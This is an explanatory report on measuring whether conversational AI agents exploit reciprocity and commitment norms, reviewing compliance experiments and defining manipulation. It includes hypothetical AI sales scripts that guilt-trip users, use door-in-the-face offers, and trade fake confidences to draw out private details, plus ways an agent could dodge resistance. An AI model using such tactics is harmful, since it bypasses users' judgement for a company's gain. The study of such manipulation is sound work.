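# Measuring whether conversational AI agents exploit human reciprocity and commitment norms

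## The question and what counts as exploitation

Reciprocity and commitment are social norms that affect how people answer requests. The reciprocity norm is the expectation that people return a favour, a concession or a confidence. The commitment norm is the expectation that people act consistently with what they have said, agreed to or begun. Salespeople and fundraisers have long used both, and psychologists have run experiments since the 1960s to find out how well this works. Those experiments usually measure compliance, which means saying yes to a request, whether or not one's opinion changes. Conversational AI agents (programs that people talk to in ordinary language, as assistants, tutors, shop staff or companions) can now make requests too. They also do people favours, ask them questions and store the answers, so a normal conversation supplies what an agent would need to appeal to either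 norm. The question is whether such agents use these norms to get a yes that the user would not otherwise have given, and how anyone could tell.

In a hypothetical example, Maya spends an evening writing a job application letter with a chat assistant. Early on, the assistant asks whether she is serious about the job, and she types yes. When the letter is finished, the assistant tells her that the company behind it also sells an interview course of six recorded lessons for $40, at a profit, and asks whether she would like it. Maya can weigh the lessons against the price and decide. In a second version, the assistant instead ends the evening by writing, "I've put a lot of work into this tonight, and you did tell me you were serious about the job. Shall I add the interview course?" This message gives Maya no new information about the lessons. It uses the reciprocity norm by implying that she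 owes the assistant for its work, and the commitment norm by implying that she should live up to her earlier yes.

From here on, exploitation means using a norm to get something that serves the requester, in a way that bypasses the user's judgement of the request itself. The second version seems to fit this definition. Explaining exactly why takes care, because people often remind each other of favours and promises, and usually nobody minds.

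### The two norms

The American sociologist Alvin Gouldner was the first to propose a universal norm of reciprocity, in 1960. As Lodewijkx (2018) summarises it in *Reciprocity, Norm of*, people should help those who have helped them, should not injure them, and may legitimately penalise anyone who fails to reciprocate. Gouldner thought that almost all societies held some form of the norm and that only the very young, the sick and the old were exempt. The return can differ in kind from the gift if both sides perceive them as equal in value, which leaves the giver free to exaggerate the gift's value. Gouldner (1960), in *La norma de reciprocidad*, the Spanish edition of the original article, also treats reciprocity as a matter of degree, with most exchanges falling between exactly equal and wholly one-sided. A lopsided exchange can persist where one party has much more power, or has many other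 sources for what it needs while the other has few. Gouldner linked this to "exploitation", an old term in political economy for unearned income from unequal exchange, and suspected that sociologists had dropped the word because it carried a value judgement.

The social psychologist Robert Cialdini studied marketers, fundraisers and salespeople by observing them and taking part in their work, reasoning that methods which fail die out along with the businesses that rely on them. He drew six principles from this, including reciprocity and consistency. Rhoads and Cialdini write in *The Business of Influence* that people who have taken a stand or gone on record tend to respond in ways that are stubbornly consistent with it, partly because they want to be consistent and partly because they want to appear so. *Commitment and Consistency* (Isenberg and Brauer, 2022) describes commitment as the mechanism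 that engages this tendency, with a pledge, a signature or a plain "yes" tying a person to later behaviour. Commitments hold best when they are voluntary, active and public. They may not even have to be made to a human. Rhoads and Cialdini cite an experiment in which Boston University students kept to a commitment made to a computer almost as consistently as to one made to a person.

Cialdini's account is wider than the commitment norm because it also includes the private wish to act consistently with one's self-image, which can operate when nobody is watching. Requesters have built routines on the reciprocity and commitment norms, such as the door-in-the-face (a large request that people refuse, then a smaller one) and the foot-in-the-door (a small request, then a larger one), but an agent can use these norms without a routine, as in Maya's case, where one sentence was enough.

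### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what defines manipulation. Robert Noggle sorts the accounts into three rough families in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026). Each can be applied to the second version of Maya's evening.

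On the first kind of account, manipulation bypasses reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold an influential version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits Maya's case badly, because the assistant's appeal is on the screen in plain words. If anything is hidden, it is the company's profit. Noggle raises the same difficulty about guilt trips and nagging, which people commonly call manipulative even though the target can hardly miss them.

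Trickery accounts do better. In a 1996 paper Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. If Maya owes the assistant nothing, then her feeling of debt is a faulty emotion, and the assistant's sentence has induced it. On pressure accounts the sentence is also manipulative, because it makes refusal awkward. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a patient who is not convinced that a drug is the best course but takes it because the doctor will be upset otherwise. Noggle has since tried to unite trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of inducing a mistake. On this view, someone who gives in to pressure fails to act on their own better judgement. It is still unclear whether the idea will convince other philosophers.

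So a test that looked only for hidden influence would pass the second version, or would catch it for the wrong reason. AI researchers have tended to write broader definitions. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rationally persuasive outputs as those likely to change a user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs are likely to change them by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the user's decision-making. "Return favours" and "stick to what you said" are good examples of such shortcuts, which can be exploited because they serve people well most of the time.

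The definition of manipulative outputs does not mention intent. This helps because nobody knows how to establish what a language model intends, and the philosophical literature gives some independent reason to leave intent out. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts work as a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out variations of a platform's interface and keeps those that raise purchases or engagement. It could settle on influences that anyone would call manipulative in a human, even though no person chose them. Cialdini's salespeople went through a similar but slower process of selection.

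El-Sayed and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what the persuasion leads to, and even honest persuasion can cause it. For example, a system might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, which damages the person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking regardless of the outcome. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) similarly distinguishes damage to people's economic interests from a deeper harm to their autonomy. Even if Maya buys the course and it gets her the job, the process harm remains.

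Not everyone accepts that last step. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation normally leaves the choice with its target and so does not take away autonomy, and Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some separate right. Even if they are right, the distinction between process and outcome is useful for measurement, because the transcript contains evidence about the process, while outcomes depend on the person and may take months to appear. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that tracking calories helps one user reach a healthy weight and harms another who is already underweight.

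### Four questions an observer can ask

The definition of exploitation needs to be one that a person with a transcript, and perhaps some knowledge of the product, could check. This can mostly be done with four questions. Each has some support in the literature, but none of these works proposes the full set or the rule for combining them.

*Is the favour or the agreement real?* A favour is real if the user received something of value that they had not already paid for, and if the agent describes it truthfully. "I've put a lot of work into this" is not truthful if the assistant wrote the letter in a few seconds. An agreement is real if the user made it freely, about the matter at hand, and on terms that still hold. When Maya said she was serious about a job, she did not agree to anything about a course. People seem to apply a similar test themselves. The Stanford Graduate School of Business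 (2015) describes studies in which participants felt less obliged to return workplace favours, in part because they doubted that the giver's motives were sincere. Using the test as a criterion of exploitation is part of this report's synthesis.

*Whose interest does the request serve?* This question comes fairly directly from El-Sayed and colleagues, who define exploitation as unjustly using a person's circumstances for the exploiter's gain, whether or not the person ends up worse off. They treat exploitation and manipulation as separate forms of influence and do not cover exploitation in their work. The definition used here combines the two, taking the gain from exploitation and the damaged judgement from manipulation. The company that runs a chat agent is normally the one that gains, so the observer has to know something about how that company makes money.

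*Is the aim disclosed?* This question comes from the hidden-influence account, including variants in which the manipulator hides the purpose but not the method. An observer can check whether the agent said what it wanted, and for whom, before it relied on the favour or the promise. But disclosure deserves less credit than it may seem to. Isenberg and Brauer report that telling people they are free to refuse makes a small first request more effective, so a line such as "no pressure at all" can itself be part of the technique.

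*Would the user have agreed on the merits?* This question derives from the second half of Robert Goodin's 1980 test for manipulation, which asks whether the interference is deceptive and whether it runs against the "putative will" of the person subject to it. Nobody can answer the question with certainty for a single user, but researchers can answer it for a group by making the same offer to similar people, with and without the appeal to the favour or the promise, and comparing how many accept. Reading the question as a comparison between groups is again this report's synthesis, though compliance researchers have always worked this way.

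The definition depends on the second and fourth questions. If a request does not serve the requester, or if the user would have agreed anyway, then no one has successfully exploited a norm, although the agent may have tried. The first and third questions concern how the user came to agree. A false favour or a concealed aim is good evidence that the user never got to judge the request properly. Exploitation is less likely when the favour is true and the aim is open, but it is still possible, since an agent can guilt-trip a user openly.

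### Three hard cases

Suppose a user asks a coaching agent to hold them to three runs a week. On Thursday the agent writes, "You've run once, and on Sunday you told me you wanted three." This appeals to the commitment norm and will probably work; Isenberg and Brauer note that reminding people of earlier commitments that fit a request makes them more likely to comply. But it is not exploitation, because the agreement is real, the user asked for the reminder, and the reminder serves the user's own interest. If the agent instead wrote, "You told me you were serious about running, so you'll want the premium plan," it would be exploiting the user, because it would be using the same commitment to benefit the company selling the plan.

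Coaching is harder to classify when the agent uses bad methods for a good aim. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a fitness coach who gives a client sound medical reasons to exercise but also shames the client's body. Noggle discusses a person who manipulates a friend into sticking to a decision to leave an abusive partner. Manipulating the friend may well be right on balance, though most people would still prefer an honest method if one were available. Such cases involve manipulation and any process harm it brings, but the requester isn't taking anything. They therefore fall outside exploitation as defined here, and an evaluator who cares about them needs to score them separately.

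A charity chatbot serves neither the user nor, in the ordinary sense, itself, but the second question still applies because the charity gets what it asked for. Rhoads and Cialdini report that the Disabled American Veterans organisation raised its response rate from 18% to 35% by enclosing a few cents' worth of personalised address labels with its appeal. If the labels caused the whole difference, about half of those who gave would not have given on the merits of the cause as presented in a plain letter. But the labels were real, the request came in the same envelope, and the purpose of the gift was obvious. This seems a mild case, and reasonable people will differ about whether it counts as exploitation. It would be much more serious if a chatbot listened to a lonely user for an hour and then mentioned the hour while asking for a donation, because the user had no reason to think they would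 be expected to repay the conversation.

A similar distinction applies to free trials. Rhoads and Cialdini list a free workout at a health spa among the gifts that lead people to buy things they otherwise wouldn't have bought. But a trial also gives the user first-hand information about the product. Someone who subscribes after two weeks because the agent was useful has judged the request on its merits, unlike someone who subscribes because the agent wrote "after everything I've done for you these two weeks". Researchers can't distinguish these cases from sales figures alone. They need the transcript, and ideally a second group of users whose trial ended with a plain notice of the price.

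### The objection that this is ordinary life

A sceptic can grant all of this and still object that the inquiry treats good manners as a problem, and ask why a chatbot should be held to a stricter standard than a neighbour. Reciprocity is how strangers come to cooperate. Lodewijkx describes the norm as a starting mechanism for new relationships and a source of stability in old ones, and Rhoads and Cialdini stress that it makes giving first safe, since the giver can count on a return. Promises would be pointless if nobody could mention them afterwards. Some philosophers even defend manipulation itself. Buss calls manipulation and deception "often quite benign and even valuable", with courtship as the main example, and Shlomo Cohen regards much everyday manipulation as a social lubricant.

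Part of the reply is that the four questions do not rule out every appeal to either norm. The running coach's appeal is acceptable under them, and so is a request for help with a fence in June from a neighbour who lent a ladder in May. The other part is that a chat agent differs from a neighbour. The neighbour gives up an afternoon, may need help in turn, and has to go on living next door, which makes the debt fair and keeps it small. A chat agent gives up nothing comparable. Any return goes to a company that may already have received the user's subscription fee and can make the same appeal to millions of people at once. Gouldner's warning about power also applies, because the company can easily do without any one user, while a user who has come to depend on the agent may have few alternatives.

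This reply is strong when the agent is asking for a purchase and weaker elsewhere. If an agent mentions in passing that it has been trying hard while asking a user to rate the conversation, or to be patient while it retries a failed search, the company gains very little and the objection seems right. Counting such remarks together with sales pressure would be a mistake, so an evaluation has to record what the agent asked for as well as how it asked.

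### Susceptibility, propensity and efficacy

Researchers who study this subject measure three different quantities, and a good deal of confusion comes from reading one of them as another.

Susceptibility is how much a tactic raises people's compliance. Experiments measure it as the share of people who agree to a request made with the tactic, minus the share who agree to the same request without it. It is a property of the people being asked, and it varies. El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, personality, knowledge of the subject and the timing of the message among the factors that affect how open someone is to persuasion. Culture also matters, so susceptibility measured in one country may not apply in another. Rhoads and Cialdini describe a survey of Citibank branches in four countries, which found that American employees felt obliged to help a colleague who had done something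 for them, while Chinese employees asked whether the colleague had ties to someone in their own unit, especially someone of high rank.

Propensity is how often an agent uses a tactic under stated conditions. It is a property of the agent, and researchers can measure it without human users by counting uses of the tactic in transcripts. The conditions need stating because an agent instructed to sell will presumably behave differently from one instructed to help.

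Efficacy is how much an agent changes what users believe or do, compared with a control condition. Measuring it requires real people. Because it includes the effect of everything the agent does, including making good arguments, high efficacy means that the agent is influential, but not necessarily that reciprocity or commitment contributed. To test whether they did, a researcher has to vary the tactic and keep the rest of the conversation fixed.

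Suppose an agent appeals to past favours in 2 of every 100 sales conversations, and each appeal raises the chance of a sale by 10 percentage points. The tactic then yields one extra sale in every 500 conversations. If another agent made equally effective appeals in 50 of every 100 conversations, it would gain one extra sale in every 20. The effect per appeal is the same for both agents, so it cannot distinguish them, and the number of appeals alone does not show whether they changed anyone's decision.

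## Experiments on people: favours, concessions and the duty to repay

In 1971 the psychologist Dennis Regan published an experiment that textbooks still use to show how a small favour affects compliance. Each participant, a male Stanford student, rated paintings alongside a confederate, a man secretly working for the experimenter. During a break the confederate left the room. In one condition he came back with two bottles of Coke and gave one to the participant, who had not asked for it. In another he came back with nothing, and in a third the experimenter brought both men a Coke instead. The confederate then asked every participant to buy raffle tickets at 25 cents each. W. W. Norton's *Compliance*, a textbook chapter, adds that the confederate said he would win $50 if he sold the most tickets, and that the experimenter had already paid the participants in quarters, so they all had the money.

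Propaganda for Change's *Cheers to that. The Reciprocity effect in action* (2015), a student write-up from the University of Warwick, reports that men bought 1.73 tickets on average if the confederate had given them a Coke, 1.08 if the experimenter had, and 0.92 if they had received nothing. The experimenter's Coke shows how much of the effect could come simply from a free drink putting people in a generous mood, whoever brought it. It raised sales by only 0.16 of a ticket, against 0.81 for the confederate's, so about four-fifths of the increase depended on the drink coming from the man who later made the request. The whole effect was worth about 20 cents a person. The confederate didn't mention the Coke when he made his request, so a favour can influence people without anyone bringing it up again.

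### Obligation or liking?

People might buy tickets from someone who brings them a drink because they feel they owe him, or because they now like him. Regan tried to separate these explanations by having the confederate answer a telephone in the waiting area before the session, politely for some participants and rudely for others. Participants bought slightly more tickets from the polite man in all three drink conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Regan concluded that the drink increased purchases mainly because participants felt they owed the confederate.

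That conclusion may hold only for small requests, such as buying a 25-cent ticket. In Robert Baron's *Behavioral effects of interpersonal attraction* (1971), 60 undergraduate women received requests from someone they had reason to like or dislike, and liking raised compliance only when the request was fairly large. A later study of favours, by Goei and colleagues in 2003, found that liking had the stronger influence.

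Shaw (2008), in *The Effects of Liking and Obligation on Compliance*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, varied liking and obligation separately. When students arrived for a study, a confederate told them the study had moved, walked them to the new room and asked them to come back afterwards to help shelve some books. In one experiment with 60 students, the confederate bumped into a passer-by on the way and either apologised, swore at them or said nothing. Of the students, 75% came back to help after the apology, 50% after the swearing and 40% when the confederate said nothing. In another experiment with 60 students, Shaw varied whether the favour seemed to inconvenience the confederate. Some students heard that showing people the way all day had kept the confederate from working, and others heard that the walk was a welcome break. In both groups 70% came back, compared with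 45% of those who heard neither remark.

A third experiment combined the two factors, with only 11 students in each group. When the favour had been costly, no students came back if the confederate was rude, while 6 of 11 did if the confederate was pleasant. Shaw takes this to mean that a debt has little effect if people dislike the person they owe. The groups are too small to settle that, and because every student in the thesis received the favour, none of the experiments measured the effect of the favour itself. Still, Shaw's results provide no evidence that making a favour look costly is enough to raise compliance.

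Shaw also reviews two findings that favours do not always make people feel indebted. Goei and Boster reported in 2005 that favours made people more grateful but not more obliged, and that gratitude, rather than obligation, raised compliance. In a 2001 study by Boster and colleagues, people who had received a favour felt no duty to keep quiet about a confederate who was cheating in an exam. The researchers suggested that such a request makes the recipient see the favour as a bribe.

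### Door-in-the-face

A requester's concession, like a gift, can work as a favour that the target repays by saying yes. In a story reprinted by W. W. Norton, Cialdini recalls a boy scout who tried to sell him a five-dollar circus ticket and, when he declined, offered him chocolate bars at a dollar each. Cialdini bought two, though he does not like chocolate. He reasoned that the boy had made a concession by asking for less, and that he had felt bound to make one in return.

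Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, tested this idea in three experiments on a university campus. All three measured whether students would agree to accompany a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. In the door-in-the-face condition, the requester first asked for two hours a week of voluntary work with young offenders for at least two years, then asked about the zoo after the student refused. Each experiment compared this with the zoo request alone and with one other control. The table gives the share who agreed to the zoo trip, along with the results of a replication in Germany.

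| Study | Large request refused, then zoo | Zoo request only | Further control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (1975) | 50% | 17% | 25%, after hearing both requests described and choosing between them |
| Experiment 2 (1975) | 56% | 32% | 11%, after refusing the large request from a different person |
| Experiment 3 (1975) | 54% | 33% | 33%, after a first request of similar size |
| Cologne replication (2021) | 51% | 38% | 30%, after a first request of similar size |

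The control in the first experiment tested perceptual contrast, the idea that a zoo trip looks small next to two years of volunteering. Students heard about both options and could compare them, but only a quarter agreed to the trip. In the second experiment, one person made the large request and another asked about the zoo. The contrast was the same as in the door-in-the-face condition, but the second person had conceded nothing, and compliance fell below the level for the zoo request alone. The third experiment tested whether people give in to anyone who asks twice. A first request of about the same size as the zoo trip made no difference to compliance. The weakness of all three experiments is their small groups, with roughly 20 to 25 students in each.

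### How large is the effect?

Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the third experiment with a much larger sample. Their confederates approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus, according to *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The rates in the table's last row and the p-value of .034 for the main comparison come from passages of their article quoted in a reader's notes, Hypothesis' *27 Matching Annotations* (2021).

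The door-in-the-face sequence therefore raised compliance by about 13 percentage points over the zoo request alone, compared with 21 points in the 1975 experiment. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 26 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The researchers left out the few people who agreed to the large request, which probably makes the estimate slightly too low because it removes the most willing volunteers from one group but not from the others. Most participants were women, and all had stopped to talk to a stranger, so the result may not apply to other people.

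Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, mostly report the effect as a correlation, r, between using the tactic and compliance. If the two groups are of equal size, their compliance rates differ by 2r√(p(1 − p)), where p is the average of the two rates. An r of .10 therefore means a difference of 10 percentage points when about half of people agree, and 6 points when a tenth do. The differences below assume that half of people agree.

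Daniel O'Keefe and Scott Hale's 1998 meta-analysis of the door-in-the-face tactic found an average r of about .10, or 10 points. In 2012 Thomas Feeley and colleagues separated verbal compliance (saying yes) from behavioural compliance (doing what one agreed to do). They found an effect of 13 points on verbal compliance across 78 comparisons, and a statistically non-significant 5 points on behavioural compliance across 39. According to a University at Buffalo press release, *Famous 'Door-In-The-Face' Persuasion Strategy Results in Verbal, But Not Behavioral Compliance* (2012), the tactic may get people to promise a donation without getting them to pay it. The *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) covered more studies and found significant effects on both outcomes, at 14 points for verbal compliance and 8 for behavioural. It also found that the behavioural effect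 had grown over the years and was larger for requests for money than for volunteering.

The Cologne result is very close to the pooled figure for verbal compliance, and 13 or 14 points is a better estimate of the tactic's effect than the 21 to 33 points of the original experiments. The difference between agreeing and following through matters for chat agents because some of their requests take effect as soon as the user agrees. If Maya's assistant can charge a stored card when she agrees to the interview course, her agreement completes the purchase. But the smaller figure for follow-through is probably the relevant one if she has to turn up for a lesson next week.

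### Why a refusal helps the next request

People who refuse a large request are more likely to agree to a smaller one, which is known as the door-in-the-face effect. Cialdini's explanation is reciprocal concessions, in which people repay the requester for asking less. A second possible explanation is contrast, in which the request seems smaller because it follows a larger one. A third is guilt, an account O'Keefe and Figgé developed in 1997. Turning down a good cause makes people feel bad, and agreeing to the smaller request lets them feel better. A fourth is self-presentation, in which people worry about how they look to the person they have just refused and say yes to repair the impression.

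These accounts differ on when the tactic should fail. If people comply to repay a concession, both requests must come from the same requester and look like parts of one negotiation, but there is no obvious reason why the cause must be a good one. If the effect comes from contrast between the requests, it shouldn't matter who makes the second one. If it comes from guilt, it should depend on the cause and fade with time, but it should survive a change of requester as long as the second request helps the same people. If it comes from self-presentation, it should occur only when the audience knows about the refusal.

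The evidence is strongest on whether the requester must stay the same. Besides the second 1975 experiment, it includes Snyder and Cunningham's telephone study, *To comply or not comply*. In that study, 32 people were first asked to answer 50 survey questions, a number chosen so that they would refuse. When a different organisation later asked them to answer 30, only 21.9% agreed, compared with 33.3% of people who had received no earlier call. Feeley and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis also found that the effect depends on keeping the same requester. These results are strong evidence against contrast as the whole explanation, and some evidence against guilt.

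The evidence for the other two conditions is weaker. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon's 1984 meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, concluded that door-in-the-face works only when the delay between requests is short and the cause is prosocial, meaning that it benefits other people or society. The 2012 meta-analysis, which covered many more studies, found a reliable effect when there was no delay and when the cause was prosocial, but found no significant difference due to either condition. Few studies have tested commercial requests, and their results are mixed. Reingen and Kernan (1979) found no significant gain over the control when the request was for commercial information. A 2008 experiment by Ebster and Neumayr, summarised in Coglode's *Door In The Face*, increased sales by offering 375 mountain hikers a large piece of cheese and then, after they refused, a piece half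 the size at half the price. A prosocial cause may therefore help, but the tactic could also work for a sales agent.

If people comply because they feel obliged to return a concession, larger concessions should have a stronger effect. A 1986 meta-analysis by Fern, Monroe and Avila found no such pattern. *Is the Door-in-the-Face a Concession?* (2017) examined three sets of published comparisons and found correlations of .35, .55 and .68 between the size of the concession and the strength of the effect. These correlations support reciprocal concessions, as the paper argues, but contrast predicts them too, because a larger concession also makes the second request look smaller.

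The replication doesn't settle the explanation either. Genschow and colleagues take their result as evidence that reciprocity norms are crucial, but comparing it with a first request of similar size rules out only persistence as an alternative. People who felt guilty or wanted to stop looking mean would have behaved the same way. Tusing and Dillard found in 2000 that participants tended to describe the situation as helping rather than bargaining, and Feeley and colleagues argued that a sense of social responsibility best fits the pattern of results. Contrast alone seems the weakest explanation, but no experiment described here cleanly separates the others, and more than one may be true.

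For favours, unlike concessions, researchers can test self-presentation directly by removing the audience. Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999) did this in *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance* with 166 undergraduates, some of whom received a small favour before the request. *Hotels re-explored*, a 2023 paper on appeals to hotel guests, notes in reviewing this literature that people return favours even when the giver will never find out. At least part of the norm is therefore internal, but an audience can add to the pressure. One field study and two laboratory experiments in *The Role of the Face Itself in the Face Effect* found that people comply with face-to-face requests partly because they anticipate the look on the requester's face, and that the effect is weaker when the face is inexpressive.

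### Returning a confidence

People also tend to reciprocate disclosure, responding to something private by revealing something about as private. The psychologist Sidney Jourard called this the dyadic effect. Collins and Miller's 1994 meta-analysis found that people like those who confide in them, confide more in those they already like, and come to like those they have confided in. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context*, a review of how conversation changes attitudes, similarly describes people returning a partner's interest and becoming more receptive to a partner who asks them to elaborate.

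Unlike in the experiments above, there may be no explicit request for people to agree to, so a researcher has to measure how much they reveal and how private it is. What people reveal in return is also valuable to a company that stores conversations, even if nobody asks them to buy anything.

### From people to chat agents

A chat agent easily meets the conditions on timing and identity, because the same agent can make both requests seconds apart. It can also do an unrequested favour in any conversation at almost no expense. The two-request tactic would probably weaken if a "sales specialist" with another name took over after the refusal, since users might then see the specialist as a different requester.

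It is less certain that users would see the favour as the agent's own. Regan's participants bought few extra tickets when the Coke came from the experimenter, and a user who pays a monthly fee may see the agent's help as something they have already bought from the company. Maya's letter is also exactly what she asked for, so an unexpected extra, such as a rewritten CV, would be closer to the Coke. Shaw adds that people may feel little debt for a favour the giver would have done for anybody, and most of a chat agent's favours are of this kind. Shaw's own results suggest that it may matter less than one would think that the agent's favours take it little effort.

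A text agent cannot look disappointed when the user refuses, and its request will often be commercial. If door-in-the-face depends on guilt or self-presentation, it will work on a chat user only if refusing software feels at least a little like refusing a person. These are reasons to expect a smaller effect from an agent than from a student on a campus, but they don't establish that the effect is smaller.

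The concession may also be false. The 1975 requesters wanted only the zoo trip and chose the larger request so that students would refuse it. An agent that opens with a package nobody is meant to buy does the same, and its concession fails the test of whether a favour is real. If the company sells the package and would have been glad to sell it to Maya, the smaller offer may be an honest alternative. The wording could be identical in both cases, so an observer may need to know what the company sells and to whom.

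The table sets out how an agent could use each tactic on Maya.

| Tactic | What the agent does, in order | Possible wording | Conditions it meets | Conditions in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour, then request | Gives something the user did not ask for; later makes a request that serves the company, with or without mentioning the favour | "I've also rewritten your CV to match the letter." Later: "Would you like to add the interview course for $40?" | The favour is unrequested, and the same agent gives and asks | Whether the user credits the agent or the company; whether a favour that costs the giver almost nothing creates a debt |
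| Door-in-the-face | Makes a request large enough for nearly everyone to refuse; waits for the refusal; at once asks for less | "Would you like a year of career coaching for $600?" After a refusal: "I understand. How about just the interview course, for $40?" | Same requester, almost no delay, visible concession | Whether refusing software causes guilt or embarrassment; whether the tactic works as well for a sale as for a good cause |
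| Reciprocal self-disclosure | Offers something that sounds personal; then asks the user about something at least as private | "I worry about giving the wrong answer too. What went wrong in your last interview?" | The agent can match the user's level of intimacy turn by turn | Whether the user takes the agent's confidence as genuine, given that it may have no such experience |

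## Experiments on people: small requests, agreements and staying consistent

In the foot-in-the-door technique, a requester asks for something so small that almost everyone agrees and comes back later for something larger, whereas door-in-the-face starts with a refusal. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named the foot-in-the-door technique and published the first two experiments on it in 1966.

In the first experiment, the researchers telephoned Californian housewives and asked whether a team of five or six men could come into their homes and classify all their household products. Of the women who received only this call, 22.2% agreed. The others had also received a call a few days earlier. Of those who had answered a few questions about the soaps they used during that earlier call, 52.8% agreed to the visit. Of those who had agreed to answer the questions but were then told that the caller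 was only signing people up, 33.3% agreed to the visit. Of those who had only heard a description of the organisation, 27.8% agreed.

The group that only heard the description measures the effect of familiarity with the caller. The women who were ready to answer had also agreed to the small request, and the women who answered had carried it out. With 36 women in each group, the percentages stand for 8, 10, 12 and 19 women, so familiarity added two women, agreeing added two more, and carrying out the request added another seven. Most of the effect seems to come from carrying out the request, but the groups are too small to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between agreeing and doing runs from about −3 to 42 percentage points. When Maya typed that she was serious about the job, she was in the position of the women who only agreed. Completing a practice interview question would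 have put her closer to the women who answered.

In the second experiment, researchers asked homeowners to put a large billboard about safe driving in their front yards. Only 4 of the 24 people (16.7%) who had not been contacted before agreed. Two weeks before the billboard request, a different person had made a small request to people in four other groups. The issue and the type of task varied between these groups. The table shows how many people in each group agreed to the billboard.

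| First request | About safe driving | About keeping California beautiful |
|---|---|---|
| Display a small sign | 76.0% of 25 | 47.6% of 21 |
| Sign a petition | 47.8% of 23 | 47.4% of 19 |

The 47.4% figure is more informative than the 76% that textbooks tend to cite. Compliance nearly tripled even though a petition about scenery has little to do with a billboard about driving, and the person who asked for the billboard behaved as if he had no connection with the first requester.

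These percentages include people who refused the small request, and the original paper does not report how many agreed to it, as Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out. Including them makes the comparison fairer, because people who agree to sign a petition are probably more agreeable than average, and counting only them would have inflated the effect. Anyone analysing chat logs could easily make this mistake, because users who accept one suggestion will tend to accept the next whether or not the first acceptance influenced them.

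### Smaller effects, and one that reverses

Later research found much weaker effects. In 1983, Beaman and colleagues pooled fifteen years of experiments and found a small average effect, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or one in the wrong direction. A year later, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* put the correlation at .17 even under the best conditions. A correlation of that size means that making the small request first raises agreement by 17 percentage points if about half of people agree overall, and by 10 points if a tenth do. The increase in Freedman and Fraser's first experiment was 31 points. The tactic worked only when the topic was prosocial, and its success depended on whether the requester offered an incentive for the first request. The delay between the requests made no difference.

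Foot-in-the-door's need for a prosocial topic matters most for an agent that sells things. Reingen and Kernan tested a commercial request and found that foot-in-the-door did better than door-in-the-face but not significantly better than simply asking. One experiment can't rule out an effect on sales, but it gives no reason to assume that the results for billboards and charities apply to them.

The effect has also been hard to replicate directly. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013. In 2003 the tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Compliance had also fallen over the decade. Perhaps people had become warier of unknown callers, and the failure has more to do with that particular request than with the tactic in general. But according to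 the paper, no later study has obtained an effect as large as the original.

*When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) varied whether the second request came immediately or two days later, and whether the same person or a different one made it. Compliance was higher than in a control group in three of the four combinations, but lower when the same person asked again immediately. This is the most awkward result for chat agents, which usually make a second request in just this way. A plausible reason for the drop is that people who have just done someone a favour feel it is no longer their turn.

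This may not fully apply to AI agents. A user who answers an agent's questions is normally getting help in return and may not see the answers as a favour. An agent could also avoid the problem by storing the user's first yes and making its larger request two days later, or by having an agent with another name make it. In a 1999 review, Jerry Burger argued that a foot-in-the-door attempt can set off several psychological processes at once, some raising compliance and others lowering it. That would explain why results vary and sometimes reverse.

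### Low-ball: changing the terms after the yes

Foot-in-the-door involves two requests, and people usually carry out the first before they hear the second. In the low-ball technique, the requester makes only one request, gets agreement on good terms, and then makes the terms worse before the person has acted. In the standard example, a car salesperson agrees to a price, then claims to have discovered that the dealership would lose money on it and raises it by $500.

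Cialdini, Cacioppo and colleagues tested the tactic in three experiments in 1978. In the first, they asked students to take part in a study that began at seven in the morning. Turnout was 24.1% when the request included the time and 52.9% when students learned the time only after agreeing. In the second, students agreed to display charity posters and then learned that they would have to fetch the posters themselves. Six of ten did so, against two of ten who knew from the start. This result is suggestive, but it comes from far too few people to rely on. In the third, the experimenters removed an attraction of the offer instead of adding a burden, and the rates were 60.4% with the tactic and 31.3% without it. The tactic worked only if people had made the first decision freely.

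*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) combined 19 comparisons from published studies. After a low-ball, 53.7% of 914 people complied, compared with 32.6% of 835 who heard the full terms at the outset. This 21-point difference is larger than the pooled estimates for door-in-the-face or foot-in-the-door. It may be somewhat too high, since the search covered only articles in English-language journals, where studies that find no effect are less likely to appear. The method was also crude, because it pooled the participants as if they had all been in one experiment.

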